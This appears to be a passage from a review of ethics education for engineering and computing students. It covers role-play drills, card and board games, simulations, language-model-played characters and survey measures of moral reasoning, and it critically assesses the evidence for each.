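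A deadline forces players to choose before they have resolved all their doubts. They may then learn the consequences and have to deal with them in the next round. In a debriefing afterwards, they drop their roles and discuss what they did and why. *Data Ethics Emergency Drill* (Hanschke, Rees and colleagues, 2024) draws on a theory that people learn through guided reflection on an experience, rather than from the experience alone.

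Few exercises have all of these features. In role-play, people speak as a character, or as themselves in an invented situation. Card and board games add turns, rules and sometimes a score. In a computer simulation, the learner makes a choice or changes a setting, and a program shows the result. There is often nobody else to persuade. In the newest kind of exercise, language models play some of the characters.

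### One round, worked through

The following round is an invented illustration. A hospital wants a model that sorts emergency patients by urgency. In tests, the model missed 3 percent of urgent cases among patients who speak the local language and 8 percent among patients who need an interpreter. That is 30 and 80 patients per 1,000 urgent cases in each group. Four players have 20 minutes to decide whether to release it. They all know these figures, and each also has a card that the others cannot see:

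- **Product manager:** The team gets a bonus if it releases the model this week. The contract allows a month's delay for a fee.
- **Engineer:** You want to be proud of the model. The 8 percent figure rests on only 150 urgent cases, of which the model missed 12.
- **Head nurse:** You want less work for your staff. Without the model, nurses miss 6 percent of urgent cases in both groups.
- **Patients' representative:** You want no group to end up worse off. One urgent patient in five needs an interpreter.

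After ten minutes the teacher hands over a message from the hospital's director, who says the department is full and wants the model tonight. The players can release the model for everyone, release it only for patients who don't need an interpreter while nurses sort the rest, or wait. At the end, each player writes down a vote and a reason before seeing anyone else's, so the engineer can't simply follow the manager. If the vote is tied, the manager decides.

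In the debriefing, the players disclose what each of them knew and work out what each option means for 1,000 urgent patients, 200 of whom need an interpreter.

| Option | Missed among 800 without an interpreter | Missed among 200 with an interpreter | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with nurses sorting everyone | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Release for everyone | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Release for the 800, with nurses sorting the 200 | 24 | 12 | 36 |

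Waiting is the worst option for patients overall, because the nurses miss more urgent cases than the model does. But a team that compares only 80 with 30 may well vote to wait, since that looks cautious. Releasing the model for everyone saves 20 patients from being overlooked, but four more are missed among those who need an interpreter. The split release leaves neither group worse off than it is now, but the players can't know that unless the nurse has told them about her 6 percent.

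The engineer's card complicates this answer. With 12 misses in 150 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 5 to 13 percent, so for these patients the model may miss slightly fewer cases than the nurses or about twice as many. The split also depends on busy staff identifying who needs an interpreter. A good team would therefore attach conditions to its vote, such as collecting more cases and reviewing the misses every week.

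The teacher then asks which players withheld a fact. A student who hid the option of a delay as the manager played the part well, and it is useful for her to say how easy it was to hide. Finally, each player says how they would vote as themselves and whom they would have called if the manager had overruled them.

This version gives players no practice in noticing, because they receive the two rates at the start. A harder version would give them only the overall rate, 4 percent, so a player would have to ask for the rates by group.

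### Role-play and team exercises

Students often don't know enough about the jobs they are acting out. Hanschke and colleagues cite earlier role-plays in which students knew so little about what a job such as chief technology officer involves that they struggled to believe in the situation. Their Data Ethics Emergency Drill avoids this by having working data scientists play themselves in an emergency involving their own company's systems.

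One to three team members help a researcher invent the emergency, which their colleagues then face without warning in an online meeting. In the first drill, participants had an hour to deal with three fake emails, each reporting a worse problem than the last. One person, called the "mole," knew the plan, told the researcher when to send the next email and filled in missing details. In the second drill, a colleague from the business side took a problem to managers, the managers briefed the data scientists, and the data scientists had to present a plan back to the business.

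The real scenarios are commercially sensitive, but the published example resembles the appointment line. In it, immigrants complain more often after a company introduces speech recognition on its phone service. The data science manager then reports that the training data contain no non-native speakers. Finally, an AI ethics researcher posts on Twitter about her father's trouble with the service, and the chief executive wants a technically sound reply.

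Sixteen people at two British companies took part in three drills. On average, they rated the drills 6.2 out of 7 for being thought-provoking and 5.75 for realism. Some of the technical staff wanted a dataset to examine, but the organizers had not provided one because they feared that people would analyze the fake data instead of discussing the dilemma.

Nine to fifteen months later, a colleague from outside the project interviewed seven of the participants. One team had faced a real clash between a customer's request and its own values shortly after its drill. A member said the team already knew how to have that discussion and treated the decision as the organization's burden rather than one person's. Three others said they had set up extra monitoring and better understood how social and environmental factors could affect their systems. Before the drill, another had known whom a model might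 discriminate against, but not what to do about it or whom to tell. The master's students interviewed in the Midwest had a similar gap between recognizing a problem and knowing how to act on it.

This is a rare attempt to find out what people did at work after a role-play. The answers are encouraging, but they are self-reports from fewer than half the participants, in teams that joined because they were interested in responsible AI. There was also no comparison team, so the monitoring might have started anyway. Some participants found the drill too isolated, and one described it as something you could "turn your brain off of." *This Is a Drill*, a doctoral thesis on the method, extends the testing to three industry teams and five rounds.

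Most students have no company of their own to draw on, so *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) puts them on an invented design team or ethics review panel. The framework has no game in the strict sense, since nobody scores points or wins. In one exercise, the team is responsible for a self-driving taxi called RoboCab. One RoboCab has blocked an ambulance at a hospital entrance. Another has driven off from an airport with a passenger's medication in the trunk, and the company has filed his suitcase as a "lost item."

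The team lists the ethical issues, matches them to requirements such as safety and human oversight, and then picks at most eight measures from a long menu. Groups reviewing a project often wanted to adopt dozens of measures, and the limit makes them argue about which problem is worse. A full session takes three hours, including half an hour of theory and 45 to 60 minutes in which groups compare and challenge each other's choices.

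Prégent and Grinbaum ran 11 pilot sessions in 2026, whose participants included 277 engineering students in France. Only 27 of those students did a design exercise like RoboCab, while the other 250 acted as reviewers. The pilots did not measure learning, so they offer evidence about how to run such a session but not about its effects. The facilitators observed that technical people tended to fix on one technical fault and miss the rest, and that beginners jumped to extremes, such as concluding that any risk of bias means nobody should build the system.

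One of the pilots, for 18 policymakers, took place in China, where the ethics course at Beijing Institute of Technology already uses simulated debates.

### Card games and a story on Mars

*Value Cards* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested a card exercise in a computer science class at Carnegie Mellon University. Teams of four met on Zoom to choose among eight versions of a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Each version had a card listing its error rates. One version wrongly flagged 15.1 percent of the Black defendants who would not reoffend, compared with 5.7 percent of the white ones.

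Some teams also received persona cards, which assigned each student an interest. The judge wanted accuracy, the defendant wanted fewer false alarms, the community member wanted fewer missed reoffenders, and the fairness advocate wanted smaller gaps between groups. Other teams received checklists of social impacts, both the cards and the checklists, or neither. Every team then tried to agree on a version and wrote a short proposal. Ten of the 14 teams reached agreement.

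Fifty-three students took a quiz on the error measures before the activity and another a week after it. Their average score rose from 68 to 84 percent. The second quiz was about loans instead of crime, so the students were able to apply the measures to a new subject. The average number of measures they chose as important for tuning an algorithm also rose, from 2.3 to 2.8. But no comparison group had a lecture instead, and the students were just starting to learn this material, so another week of the course or practice from the first quiz could explain part of the gain.

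The comparison between card sets is more informative, because the teams differed only in which cards they received. On a seven-point scale, students rated how well they understood the other parties' perspectives. Those with both sets averaged 6.3, those with neither 5.8, those with personas alone 5.7, and those with checklists alone 5.0. Personas alone therefore did no better than an ordinary discussion of the model cards. The checklist may have taken time away from talking about the people affected. Teams with both sets mostly ignored the checklist, so it is hard to say why they scored highest.

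Another set of cards was meant to encourage technology companies' staff to reflect critically on their work. Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues (2023) report in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* that using the cards helped people speak more equally, which reduced gaps in power. For a junior engineer, this could matter more than the cards' content.

The engineering educators Scott Streiner, Daniel Burkey and their colleagues have developed three games for first-year engineering students. Burkey, Streiner and colleagues (2023), in *Engineering Ethics through High-Impact Game-Based Ethical Interventions*, describe how they work:

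- In Cards Against Engineering Ethics, modeled on the party game Cards Against Humanity, players match response cards to prompts about engineering ethics.
- In Toxic Workplaces, players hear a dilemma and work together to rank possible responses from the least to the most commonly chosen. They then turn the cards over to see the real percentages, and score more points the closer their order was.
- In Mars: An Ethical Expedition, students are engineers in a new colony, and a dilemma each week determines what happens next.

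The edition on the University of Pittsburgh's *Toxic Workplaces* page has 37 situations, each with 6 to 17 responses. Mars lasts 12 weeks, and each part ends in a choice between two actions, according to the university's *Mars* page. Classes originally voted on each choice. A newer version runs as an app, so each student can follow a separate story and face the consequences of their own decisions.

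Mars's designers matched its dilemmas with ones that had the same underlying conflict in the Engineering Ethical Reasoning Instrument, a standard test of engineering students' moral reasoning. Students' answers to the two agreed most when the Mars version was abstract and differed most when it was detailed and involved the student personally. A questionnaire alone would have missed this. An engineer who says on paper that she would report a fault may well answer differently when her friend caused it.

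### Computer simulations

Some computer simulations give students a role in a story. In PEaRCE, a program for computing students, each student plays an employee on a fictional technology project. Students can consult only some of the people affected before they decide. Afterwards, they see which ethical issues they covered and get links to real cases. *Using a Game-Based Learning Approach to Help Students Understand the Importance* (Kasumovic, Dean and Pollo, 2025) describes a game in which first-year science students command a space colony. After playing, the students saw how their classmates had decided, which gives a large class some of the benefit of a debriefing. Surveys showed that the students' ethical perspectives changed, though not necessarily for the better.

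Other exercises have no story and let the learner experiment with an AI system. In one of Google's "Explorables," a reader changes how a dataset defines its categories and watches the model's classifications change. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of four such tutorials with 605 American adults recruited online. About a third used an interactive tutorial, a third read the same explanation as a static document, and a third got no tutorial. Before and after, all participants answered questions about real AI failures, such as whom a résumé filter would disadvantage and what to do about it.

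People who used the interactive version improved on most topics, and the paper presents this as evidence that simulations work. But the comparison between groups provides little evidence for that. After adjusting for earlier scores, people who read the static text scored one percentage point lower than those who used the simulation (p = 0.642), and people who had no tutorial scored four points lower (p = 0.127). Neither difference was statistically significant.

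The simulation did better on questions about topics people had not studied. Its users scored 14 points higher on these than people who had no tutorial, but their six-point lead over readers of the static text could again be chance (p = 0.19). Zhao and colleagues also count equal scores on studied and unstudied topics as successful transfer. That test is too easy to pass, because someone who learned nothing from the tutorial could also score equally on both.

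The participants were not engineering students, they spent minutes rather than weeks on the material, and they used the simulations without a group discussion or debriefing. These limits make the trial poor evidence against full role-play, though it is still good evidence that making a text interactive does not by itself improve learning much.

### Characters played by AI

Role-play can require perspectives from other fields, such as social work, that few people in an engineering class can represent. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the missing roles. Forty-five undergraduates studying science or engineering in South Korea worked in 15 groups of three, each with three AI participants and an AI facilitator. The AI participants played a social welfare student who stressed care for people at risk of exclusion, a philosophy student who stressed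 duties, and an engineering student who stressed practicality.

The groups acted as engineers designing a contact lens that records memories, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Following the tabletop game Judgment Call, they listed the people the lens would affect, wrote imaginary product reviews from those people's points of view, identified the main problems and proposed solutions. The facilitator assigned turns, kept time and summarized. Participants knew which members of their group were AI.

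Students rated their own awareness of ethical issues and their ability to reason about consequences before and after an hour's discussion. Both ratings rose by more than one standard deviation (d = 1.43 and 1.28), which is a very large change for such a short session. However, these ratings measure what students believed about themselves. They rated statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions," and few people would rate themselves lower after an hour of practicing that. The study had no comparison group and no later test.

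The students' comments are more informative than their ratings. One student found himself wondering, as he looked for solutions, whether they would satisfy the social welfare character. Role-play is meant to produce this kind of perspective-taking. Others valued how this character kept raising the same concern, when a real student outnumbered by engineers might have given up.

But the AI characters were too agreeable. They rarely argued back unless someone said something outrageous, such as that engineers don't need to care about ethics. Students rated their human partners higher for contribution, diversity of views and influence. Yet students put 59 of their 74 questions, about 80 percent, to the AI characters, compared with 60 percent if they had spread their questions evenly. Several said that questioning a machine felt less confrontational.

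That is a serious drawback for this kind of training, because an engineer who has to challenge her manager needs practice at the uncomfortable part, and the AI characters let students avoid it. Seo and colleagues suggest making the characters argue back and requiring students to answer a human before turning to the AI. The system ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026. A newer one might hold its position more firmly if a teacher asked for that, but students would still be tempted to question the AI instead of a classmate.

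### Whether games beat a lecture or a discussion

In at least one direct test in engineering ethics, games had no statistically significant advantage over lectures. *Game-Based Ethical Instruction in Undergraduate Engineering* (2023) compared first-year students who played games with others who had lectures, and reasoning scores rose in all groups.

Burkey and colleagues found a similar result with their games, which more than 400 first-year students at three universities had played by 2023. Reasoning scores did not change significantly after ethics teaching, whether students had played games or worked through traditional case studies, and all the effects were small. Along with the trial of interactive tutorials, these findings give little reason to expect a game to improve reasoning more than a competent lecture or case discussion would.

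The designers respond that the tests are at fault. They compared a small group of final-year students' reasoning scores with the same students' first-year scores and found no significant change. A test that detects no effect from three or more years of university may also miss the effect of an afternoon card game. It is also possible that the degree taught the students little about ethics. The Mars results strengthen the designers' argument, since students answered differently once a dilemma became personal. Streiner, Burkey and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Affordances of Playful Learning in Ethics Education*, arguing that play can itself serve as the assessment because students make their own decisions instead of commenting on someone else's.

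This is a reasonable criticism of the tests, but if they can't detect learning, then nobody has shown that games teach more. Using a game as the test would favor students who have already played it, because they know how it works and the lecture group does not. A fairer design would give both sets of students an exercise that neither had seen, such as the triage round, and count how many in each set ask for the miss rate by group.

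The evidence that people enjoy these methods is mostly praise from participants. The industry teams rated their drills highly, and the Korean students said they welcomed a rare chance to discuss ethics, but neither study compared these responses with those of people in an ordinary class. The most direct evidence on later action is the seven interviews after the emergency drills, which had no lecture group for comparison. The best current case for these methods is therefore that they let students practice skills a lecture can only explain, such as getting a manager to reveal a fact she is withholding.

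### Novelty, caricature and practice at winning

A new activity can raise interest and scores just because it is new. Seo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and explain that they had no control group because a lecture would not be equally novel, a group of three students without the AI would be smaller, and a group of six students would differ in too many other ways. These problems make it hard to find out why the system works, but a comparison with six students following the same four stages without AI would still do much to help a teacher decide whether to use it. Novelty is less of a problem for Mars because its story lasts 12 weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off.

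Roles can also turn into caricatures. A real defendant cares about more than the false alarm rate, and some of the students using Value Cards called the personas oversimplified. Others identified too closely with their personas. One said the card "made me defensive" and left less room for considering the other personas. Shen and colleagues reply that the cards are only a starting point, and that a fairly uniform class with little knowledge of the courts needed some help to begin. They suggest letting students write their own personas, or building them with the communities concerned. Swapping roles halfway through would be an easier remedy for defensiveness, because each student would have to argue against the position they had just defended.

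The last worry is that players learn how to win rather than how to act ethically. Toxic Workplaces is the clearest example, because its score rewards predicting what most people would choose, whether or not it is right. A cynical student who expects her peers to keep quiet about a fault could score very well. The designers care more about the discussion than the score, and they expect differences between the players' ranking and the real one to start it. They add in *Game On*, an article in the American Society for Engineering Education's magazine, *ASEE Prism*, that games remove the social pressure to be right and start conversations that students might otherwise avoid.

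The game may even teach something that a lecture on duties would not, because a student who finds out that most of her peers would stay silent learns how little help to expect when she raises a concern. Players could easily learn more from it by ranking the responses twice, first by what people would do and then by what they ought to do, and spending the debriefing on the cards whose rank changed.

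## What students' test scores and attitudes show

The designers of the engineering ethics games blamed the tests when students' reasoning scores hardly changed. If they are right, the problem affects more than games, because many studies of ethics teaching use the same two questionnaires, the DIT-2 and the ESIT. Other researchers ask students what they care about or how confident they feel. These surveys are easier to understand, but students can also more easily give answers that make them look good.

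### How a dilemma becomes a score

The Defining Issues Test, second version (DIT-2), presents five general moral dilemmas. The Engineering and Science Issues Test (ESIT), which Jason Borenstein and his colleagues developed at Georgia Tech, has six, all from engineering or science. In both tests, students say what the person in each dilemma should do, then rate how much each of 12 considerations matters to that decision and rank the four that matter most.

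Researchers sort the considerations into three kinds, following a theory that Rest and others adapted from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Preconventional considerations are about self-interest, conventional ones about law, authority and social norms, and postconventional ones about universal principles such as justice. The appointment line would make a plausible ESIT dilemma. A preconventional consideration would be whether a delay will cost the engineer her bonus. A conventional one would be whether company policy allows a release when the overall error rate is below 8 percent, and a postconventional one would be whether it is fair to give one group of patients a much worse service.

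The P score is the percentage of ranking points that go to postconventional considerations. A first-place ranking earns four points, second place three, third place two and fourth place one, for a total of 10 points per dilemma and 50 across the DIT-2's five dilemmas. A student who ranks postconventional considerations first and third on one dilemma gets 4 + 2 = 6 points. If she gets 4, 3, 7 and 0 on the other four, her total is 20 out of 50, and her P score is 40. The ESIT has 60 points, and studies that use it tend to report the share as a decimal, so 24 points would be 0.40.

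The P score doesn't depend on where the other points went. A student who gave her remaining 30 points to the law and one who gave them to self-interest would both score 40. The N2 score separates them by combining the P score with a measure of how far each student rated postconventional considerations above preconventional ones, relative to how widely her ratings vary. A student can therefore raise her N2 without changing any ranks, by rating the bonus as less important. In the studies below, N2 averages in the 30s on the DIT-2 and around 3 on the ESIT, so scores on the two tests can't be compared directly.

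Neither score measures conduct or even depends on what the student decides. A student who would release the appointment line on Friday and one who would delay it get the same score if they rate and rank the considerations the same way. Students also have nothing to lose by ranking fairness above the bonus.

The tests also provide a list of considerations, so students don't have to think of any themselves. A student who recognizes a good reason on a list may still not think of it at work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of computing students who had to explain their own decisions about invented cases. Their ethics course had covered various ethical theories, but few of the students mentioned the theories or seemed to apply them.

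### Scores before and after a course

One of the larger gains was among engineering students at a joint institute of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Michigan. They must take a two-credit course called Global Engineering Ethics, which the institute offers partly to meet ABET's ethics outcomes. Students start with cases from around the world and derive principles from them, instead of applying Western theories to Western disasters. Clancy and Zhu's *Exploring the relations between ethical reasoning and moral intuitions* reports on students who took the ESIT on the first and last days of the course in 2019 and 2020.

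The average P score of the 99 matched students rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and their average N2 score rose from 2.40 to 3.37. Psychologists would call these gains, of 0.50 and 0.60 standard deviations respectively, medium-sized. The P score gain looks smaller in terms of students' answers. An extra 0.06 is 3.6 points out of 60, slightly less than a student would gain by moving one postconventional consideration from unranked to first place on one of the six dilemmas.

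More than 200 students completed the survey each time, so the 99 are fewer than half of those in the course. Some had joined or dropped out after the first day, and others failed checks for careless answers. The study had no comparison group, but Clancy and Zhu point to earlier research in which people who received no education did not make similar gains just by getting older. That is a good reason to think the students hadn't simply matured over a semester. However, they were taking the same test a second time, after practicing reasoning toward principles in the course, and some of them may have learned which considerations sound most ethical.

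In a Chinese study, *The Application Study of Engineering and Science Issues Test* (Luo, DeWitt and Kamaruddin, 2022), three classes of new postgraduates at one university took the Engineering and Science Issues Test in Chinese before and after a 16-hour course. Two classes studied science and engineering ethics, including exercises in reasoning about dilemmas. The third, a comparison class, studied only research norms and misconduct. About three-quarters of the students were in engineering or technology.

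| Students tested with the ESIT | Number | N2 before | N2 after | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai course (Clancy and Zhu) | 99 | 2.40 | 3.37 | 0.60 |
| Ethics classes (Luo and colleagues) | 287 | 2.67 | 2.92 | about 0.2 |
| Research norms class (Luo and colleagues) | 194 | 2.92 | 3.06 | about 0.1 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that teaching engineering ethics significantly improved students' judgment, but they did not test whether the ethics classes gained more than the other class, which never practiced with dilemmas. The gain was statistically significant in the ethics classes (p = 0.001) and not in the other class (p = 0.073). Going by their published figures, the two gains differ by about 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.21 in either direction, so the extra ethics content may have made no difference. The other class gained more than half as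 much as the ethics classes, and it started roughly where they finished.

The P score, which reflects how highly students rank principles, hardly changed in either group (it rose from 0.465 to 0.470 in the ethics classes). Almost all of the N2 gain must therefore have come from students rating self-interest lower relative to principle.

Two other features of the study make its results hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues discarded questionnaires with very different results on the first and second tests, which may have removed careless answers but could also have removed the students who learned the most. Many students also lost patience with answering the same long test again, which may have hidden some real learning. Both the DIT-2 and the ESIT include a few impressive-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who aren't reading properly, and students in both groups rated these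 statements higher the second time.

Longer teaching doesn't reliably produce larger gains either. Clancy and Zhu cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Antes and colleagues and an older study as early evidence that standalone courses work better than embedded modules, and that more time on ethics does not necessarily lead to better results. In their own data, students who had already had some ethics teaching scored no higher at the start of the Shanghai course than students who'd had none, whatever form that teaching had taken. A sample of 99 could easily miss a small difference, but the result is what one would expect if gains fade.

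### Whether the tests favor Western and liberal views

The scoring ranks reasoning from universal principles as the most advanced kind, above reasoning from authority or social norms. Critics object that this ranking is itself a moral view, more common among Western liberals than among other groups. Clancy and Zhu report that Americans, native English speakers and people with more liberal politics tend to score higher on these tests, while East Asians tend to use more preconventional and conventional reasoning. In some studies, international students have also gained less from engineering ethics teaching. Later research suggests that their lower scores are due to culture rather than their English.

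The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a broader idea of morality. People rate how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with a set of moral statements. The answers produce five scores. Care and fairness are about protecting individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are about holding groups together. Westerners and liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, whereas East Asians and conservatives tend to value all five.

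Clancy and Zhu compared the Shanghai students' answers to this questionnaire with their ESIT results, and principled reasoning did not seem foreign to the students. Those who placed more importance on care and fairness had higher P scores (a correlation of 0.37), as in earlier American research. That research also found lower scores among people who placed more importance on loyalty, authority and sanctity, but in Shanghai there was no significant link (0.11), so a student could value loyalty and still reason from principles. By the end of the course, students attached more importance to both fairness and loyalty.

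The gap with American students also nearly closed. Before ethics teaching, a sample of 319 American students had an average N2 of 2.97, compared with 2.40 in Shanghai. Afterwards, the American average was 3.41 and the Shanghai average was 3.37. Clancy and Zhu see some support here for the philosopher Michael Davis's argument that engineering has a professional culture stronger than national cultures. On that view, it is reasonable to score Chinese and American engineers in the same way, because both have the same professional obligations.

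This reply is only partly convincing. If the tests do favor Western answers, students who learned to give those answers would also close the gap. The Shanghai students were also a poor sample for detecting bias, since they attended one of China's top universities, studied in English and followed a curriculum modeled on Michigan's. The tests' categories fit them poorly in one respect. Before the course, students who cared more about loyalty, authority and sanctity used conventional reasoning less, although the theory behind the tests treats these as conventional concerns.

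Postgraduates tested in Chinese had starting N2 scores of 2.67 and 2.92, not far below the American average, which is somewhat reassuring. But they were about 24 years old, and scores tend to rise with age. Luo and colleagues also warn that Chinese students may misread questions that assume knowledge of foreign engineering associations and their codes.

Ranking principle above convention poses a further problem for engineers. Someone who refuses to skip a safety test because regulations require it is reasoning conventionally, but often protects the public better than someone who works out each case from first principles. It is safer to use the scores to follow the same students over time than to rank countries or judge who would make the better engineer.

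### What embedded teaching seems to change

Researchers who evaluate embedded modules usually ask students about their interest and confidence instead of testing their reasoning. In Harvard's pilot, for example, 85 percent of students agreed that the guest lecture on ethics had made them more interested in the moral issues it covered.

Diane Horton and her colleagues at the University of Toronto have studied these modules more systematically. They developed a survey called Ethics Attitudes and Self-Efficacy, in which computing students report their interest in ethics and technology and their confidence in handling ethical problems. According to Abdalla and colleagues, first-year students' scores improved after an ethics module in a technical course, and did so again in a follow-up study. Adding more modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores fell between semesters,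 but a module in the next semester brought them back to their earlier level.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, a department with four modules should probably spread them over four semesters. Because scores dropped between semesters, a survey in the last week of class will overstate the lasting effect. The scores also measure confidence, which proved fragile in the interviews with master's students in the Midwest.

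*Defining a Successful Engineering Career* (Frye and Streiner, 2026), the largest recent survey, compares students who remember different kinds of ethics teaching. In it, 1,675 first-year engineering students in the United States, China and the Netherlands rated from 0 to 4 how important three things are to a successful engineering career. They also reported whether they had taken a dedicated ethics course for technical professions, a general ethics or philosophy course, or other courses with ethics content.

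The table shows odds ratios, which compare students who reported each kind of teaching with those who did not. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 1.76 means that if half of the students without that teaching gave the top rating, about 64 percent of those with it would. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Kind of ethics teaching reported | Professional and ethical responsibilities | Understanding the consequences of technology | Understanding how people use machines |
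|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics content in other courses | 1.76* | 1.21* | 1.49* |
| Dedicated course for technical professions | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.46* |
| General ethics or philosophy course | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.98 |

Frye and Streiner conclude that embedded teaching is the most effective form. The evidence against general philosophy courses is fairly consistent, since all three ratios are close to 1. The evidence that embedded teaching works better than a dedicated engineering ethics course is much weaker, because their ratios are similar in the last column and the survey report includes no test of the difference.

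Differences in what students remember could also produce this pattern. An hour on ethics in a physics or programming class is easier to forget than a whole ethics course, and the students who remember it may be the ones who already cared about ethics. Students were surveyed only once, so the results cannot separate this selection effect from an effect of teaching. Because these were first-year students, some of the teaching they reported may have taken place before university. Frye and Streiner recommend surveying students before and after they are taught.

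Most of the responses came from one American university. The University of Pittsburgh supplied 1,040, or 62 percent, while four institutions in China supplied 387 and Delft supplied 166. American students gave the highest ratings on all three questions. If they had also encountered more embedded ethics than the other students, some of the apparent benefit of embedded ethics could be a difference between countries.

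For professional and ethical responsibilities, Frye and Streiner give an odds ratio of 2.34 for American students compared with Chinese students, and also 2.34 for Chinese students compared with Dutch students. Two separate estimates would be unlikely to match to two decimal places, so the model probably treated the three countries as equal steps on an ordered scale, like small, medium and large. If so, the figure does not measure the actual gap between any two countries. A model with a separate estimate for each country would fix this.

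### What happens over a whole degree

Students may become less concerned about the public while they train as engineers. The best-known evidence comes from *Trained to Disengage?* (2010) by Erin Cech, the sociologist who helped create the Michigan elective on public welfare. She followed 245 students who entered engineering programs in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts, Olin College and Smith College. They rated the three items that Frye and Streiner later borrowed, but on a scale from 1 to 5.

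| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 | −0.12 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 | −0.45 |
| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 | −0.73 |
| All three combined | 4.35 | 3.89 | −0.46 |

The fall was smallest for professional and ethical responsibilities, the item closest to what ethics courses usually teach. Students still thought ethics mattered in the abstract, but they had become much less convinced that an engineer needs to understand the people who use a machine. Such understanding would lead someone to ask which callers the appointment line fails.

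By their fourth year, students also gave slightly less importance to improving society and noticeably less to promoting racial understanding. Their average score on a four-item scale of such values fell from 2.90 to 2.72.

Cech blames the programs for students' declining concern for the public. Students said their programs put much more emphasis on mathematics and science than on ethical issues, the humanities or policy. Those who saw less emphasis on ethics and society in their first year also tended to lose more of their concern for the public. Cech's evidence is not strong enough to support her claim that this relationship is causal. Her models control for which college a student attended, so they mostly compare classmates who perceived the same college differently. Students who care more about the public may notice and remember more of what their program does about ethics and society.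 She also did not compare engineering students with students in other subjects, whose idealism may fade at a similar rate.

Cech later expanded the study to 326 people and followed them until 18 months after graduation. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she attributes the decline to three beliefs that students absorb: that social and political concerns have no place in "real" engineering, that technical skills are separate from social ones and worth more, and that people succeed through talent and effort, so those who are worse off have mainly themselves to blame. This is why she advises putting ethics into purely technical courses.

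Graduates who took engineering jobs did not regain their interest in public welfare, according to a summary of the article *Culture of disengagement in engineering education*. The summary also says the results varied little among the four colleges, despite their very different missions. That is bad news for reformers, since Olin and Smith had tried to make ethical engagement an explicit part of their programs.

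A cohort can also become less idealistic if its idealists leave engineering. *Disengaging or Disappearing*, a later paper on socially motivated engineering students, considers this possibility. Such departures can't explain the 2010 results, because that analysis followed the same people and included only those who stayed in engineering. Any departures would add to the decline among those who stayed.

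All of these students started their degrees before smartphones or ChatGPT, and they came from only four colleges, so the decline may be larger or smaller today. Repeating the study now would be useful, especially at universities that have since embedded ethics in their technical courses.

In another American study, by contrast, moral reasoning scores rose. *Two Years Later* (Harding, Carpenter and Finelli, 2013) reports results for 450 students at 16 institutions who were surveyed in 2010 and again in 2012. Nearly all were in their first or second year at the start. Their average N2 score on the DIT-2 rose from 32.98 to 38.18, a gain of 0.36 standard deviations.

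The students' knowledge of ethics did not improve. On five questions like those in the licensing exam for new American engineers, they averaged 2.94 correct answers at the start and 3.02 two years later. That looks like a failure of teaching, since codes of ethics are among the easiest parts of the subject to teach and test. Yet 77 percent of the students were satisfied with their ethics education.

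Harding and colleagues could not tell whether the reasoning gain came from ethics teaching or from growing older, because moral reasoning tends to improve with age up to a point. The students reported only about two more ethics lessons or activities than they had two years before, which is not much to explain such a gain. Studies like this one give a useful baseline for judging single courses. A gain of 0.36 over two years is about 0.09 per semester. The gain of 0.60 in Shanghai was well above that, though the tests were different. The gain of about 0.2 in the Chinese ethics classes was not far above it.

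Students in this study also reported more dishonesty as their reasoning improved. The share who said they had cheated at least once rose from about 51 to 65 percent. But the share who did volunteer work also rose, from 50 to 61 percent, so the results don't show a general decline in behavior. These are averages, so they don't show whether the students whose reasoning improved most were the ones who cheated. Copying a problem set is also a rather weak indicator of whether someone would hide a safety fault.

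*Three-Year Study Reveals AI Ethics Skills Grow Unevenly in Students* (2026) reports that computer science students in Nigeria made substantial gains over three years in their awareness of AI ethics, their reflection on it and how responsibly they thought they used AI. The three developed independently rather than as a coordinated progression from knowledge to action, which suggests that the parts of AI ethics training may not build on each other as courses assume.

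If awareness led to reflection and reflection to responsible use, the students who gained most in one should tend to gain in the next. The gains were instead independent of each other. This fits the weak correlations that Di You found among dental students' moral capacities, though here too unreliable measures could hide real links. "Responsible use" was also the students' own opinion of how they used AI, which doesn't show what they would do when building it.

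### Values in the job search

For many computing students, choosing where to apply for jobs is the first ethical decision of their careers with real consequences. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Their main analysis covers the 90 who were in their fourth year or had just graduated.

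Respondents first named the companies they had applied to and ranked what mattered to them in a job. They then said whether they would mind their work being used for military purposes, or by a company that exploited workers, harmed the environment, invaded people's privacy or damaged their mental health. Respondents whose concerns clashed with the record of a company on their list were told about the conflict and asked for their thoughts.

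Most respondents put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. Those whose applications conflicted with their values often explained that they needed the money, or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid. One said they would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless." Rest's "motivation" therefore depends partly on what a person can afford, since people with savings or a second offer can more easily turn down an employer.

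Abdalla and colleagues recruited participants through departments, professors and online forums, and they warn that people who answer unpaid surveys are often more socially engaged than average. Computing students in general may therefore give ethics even less weight than the respondents did. Applying to a company also doesn't show that a student would behave badly there, and a worried engineer might do more good inside a company than outside it.

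All the respondents' institutions taught some AI ethics, so the survey does not show whether the teaching made a difference. Respondents might have cared even less without it. A similar survey could include graduates who were never required to study ethics. They would not be hard to find, since about 45 percent of American computer science programs have no such requirement.

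## Whether training changes design decisions in experiments

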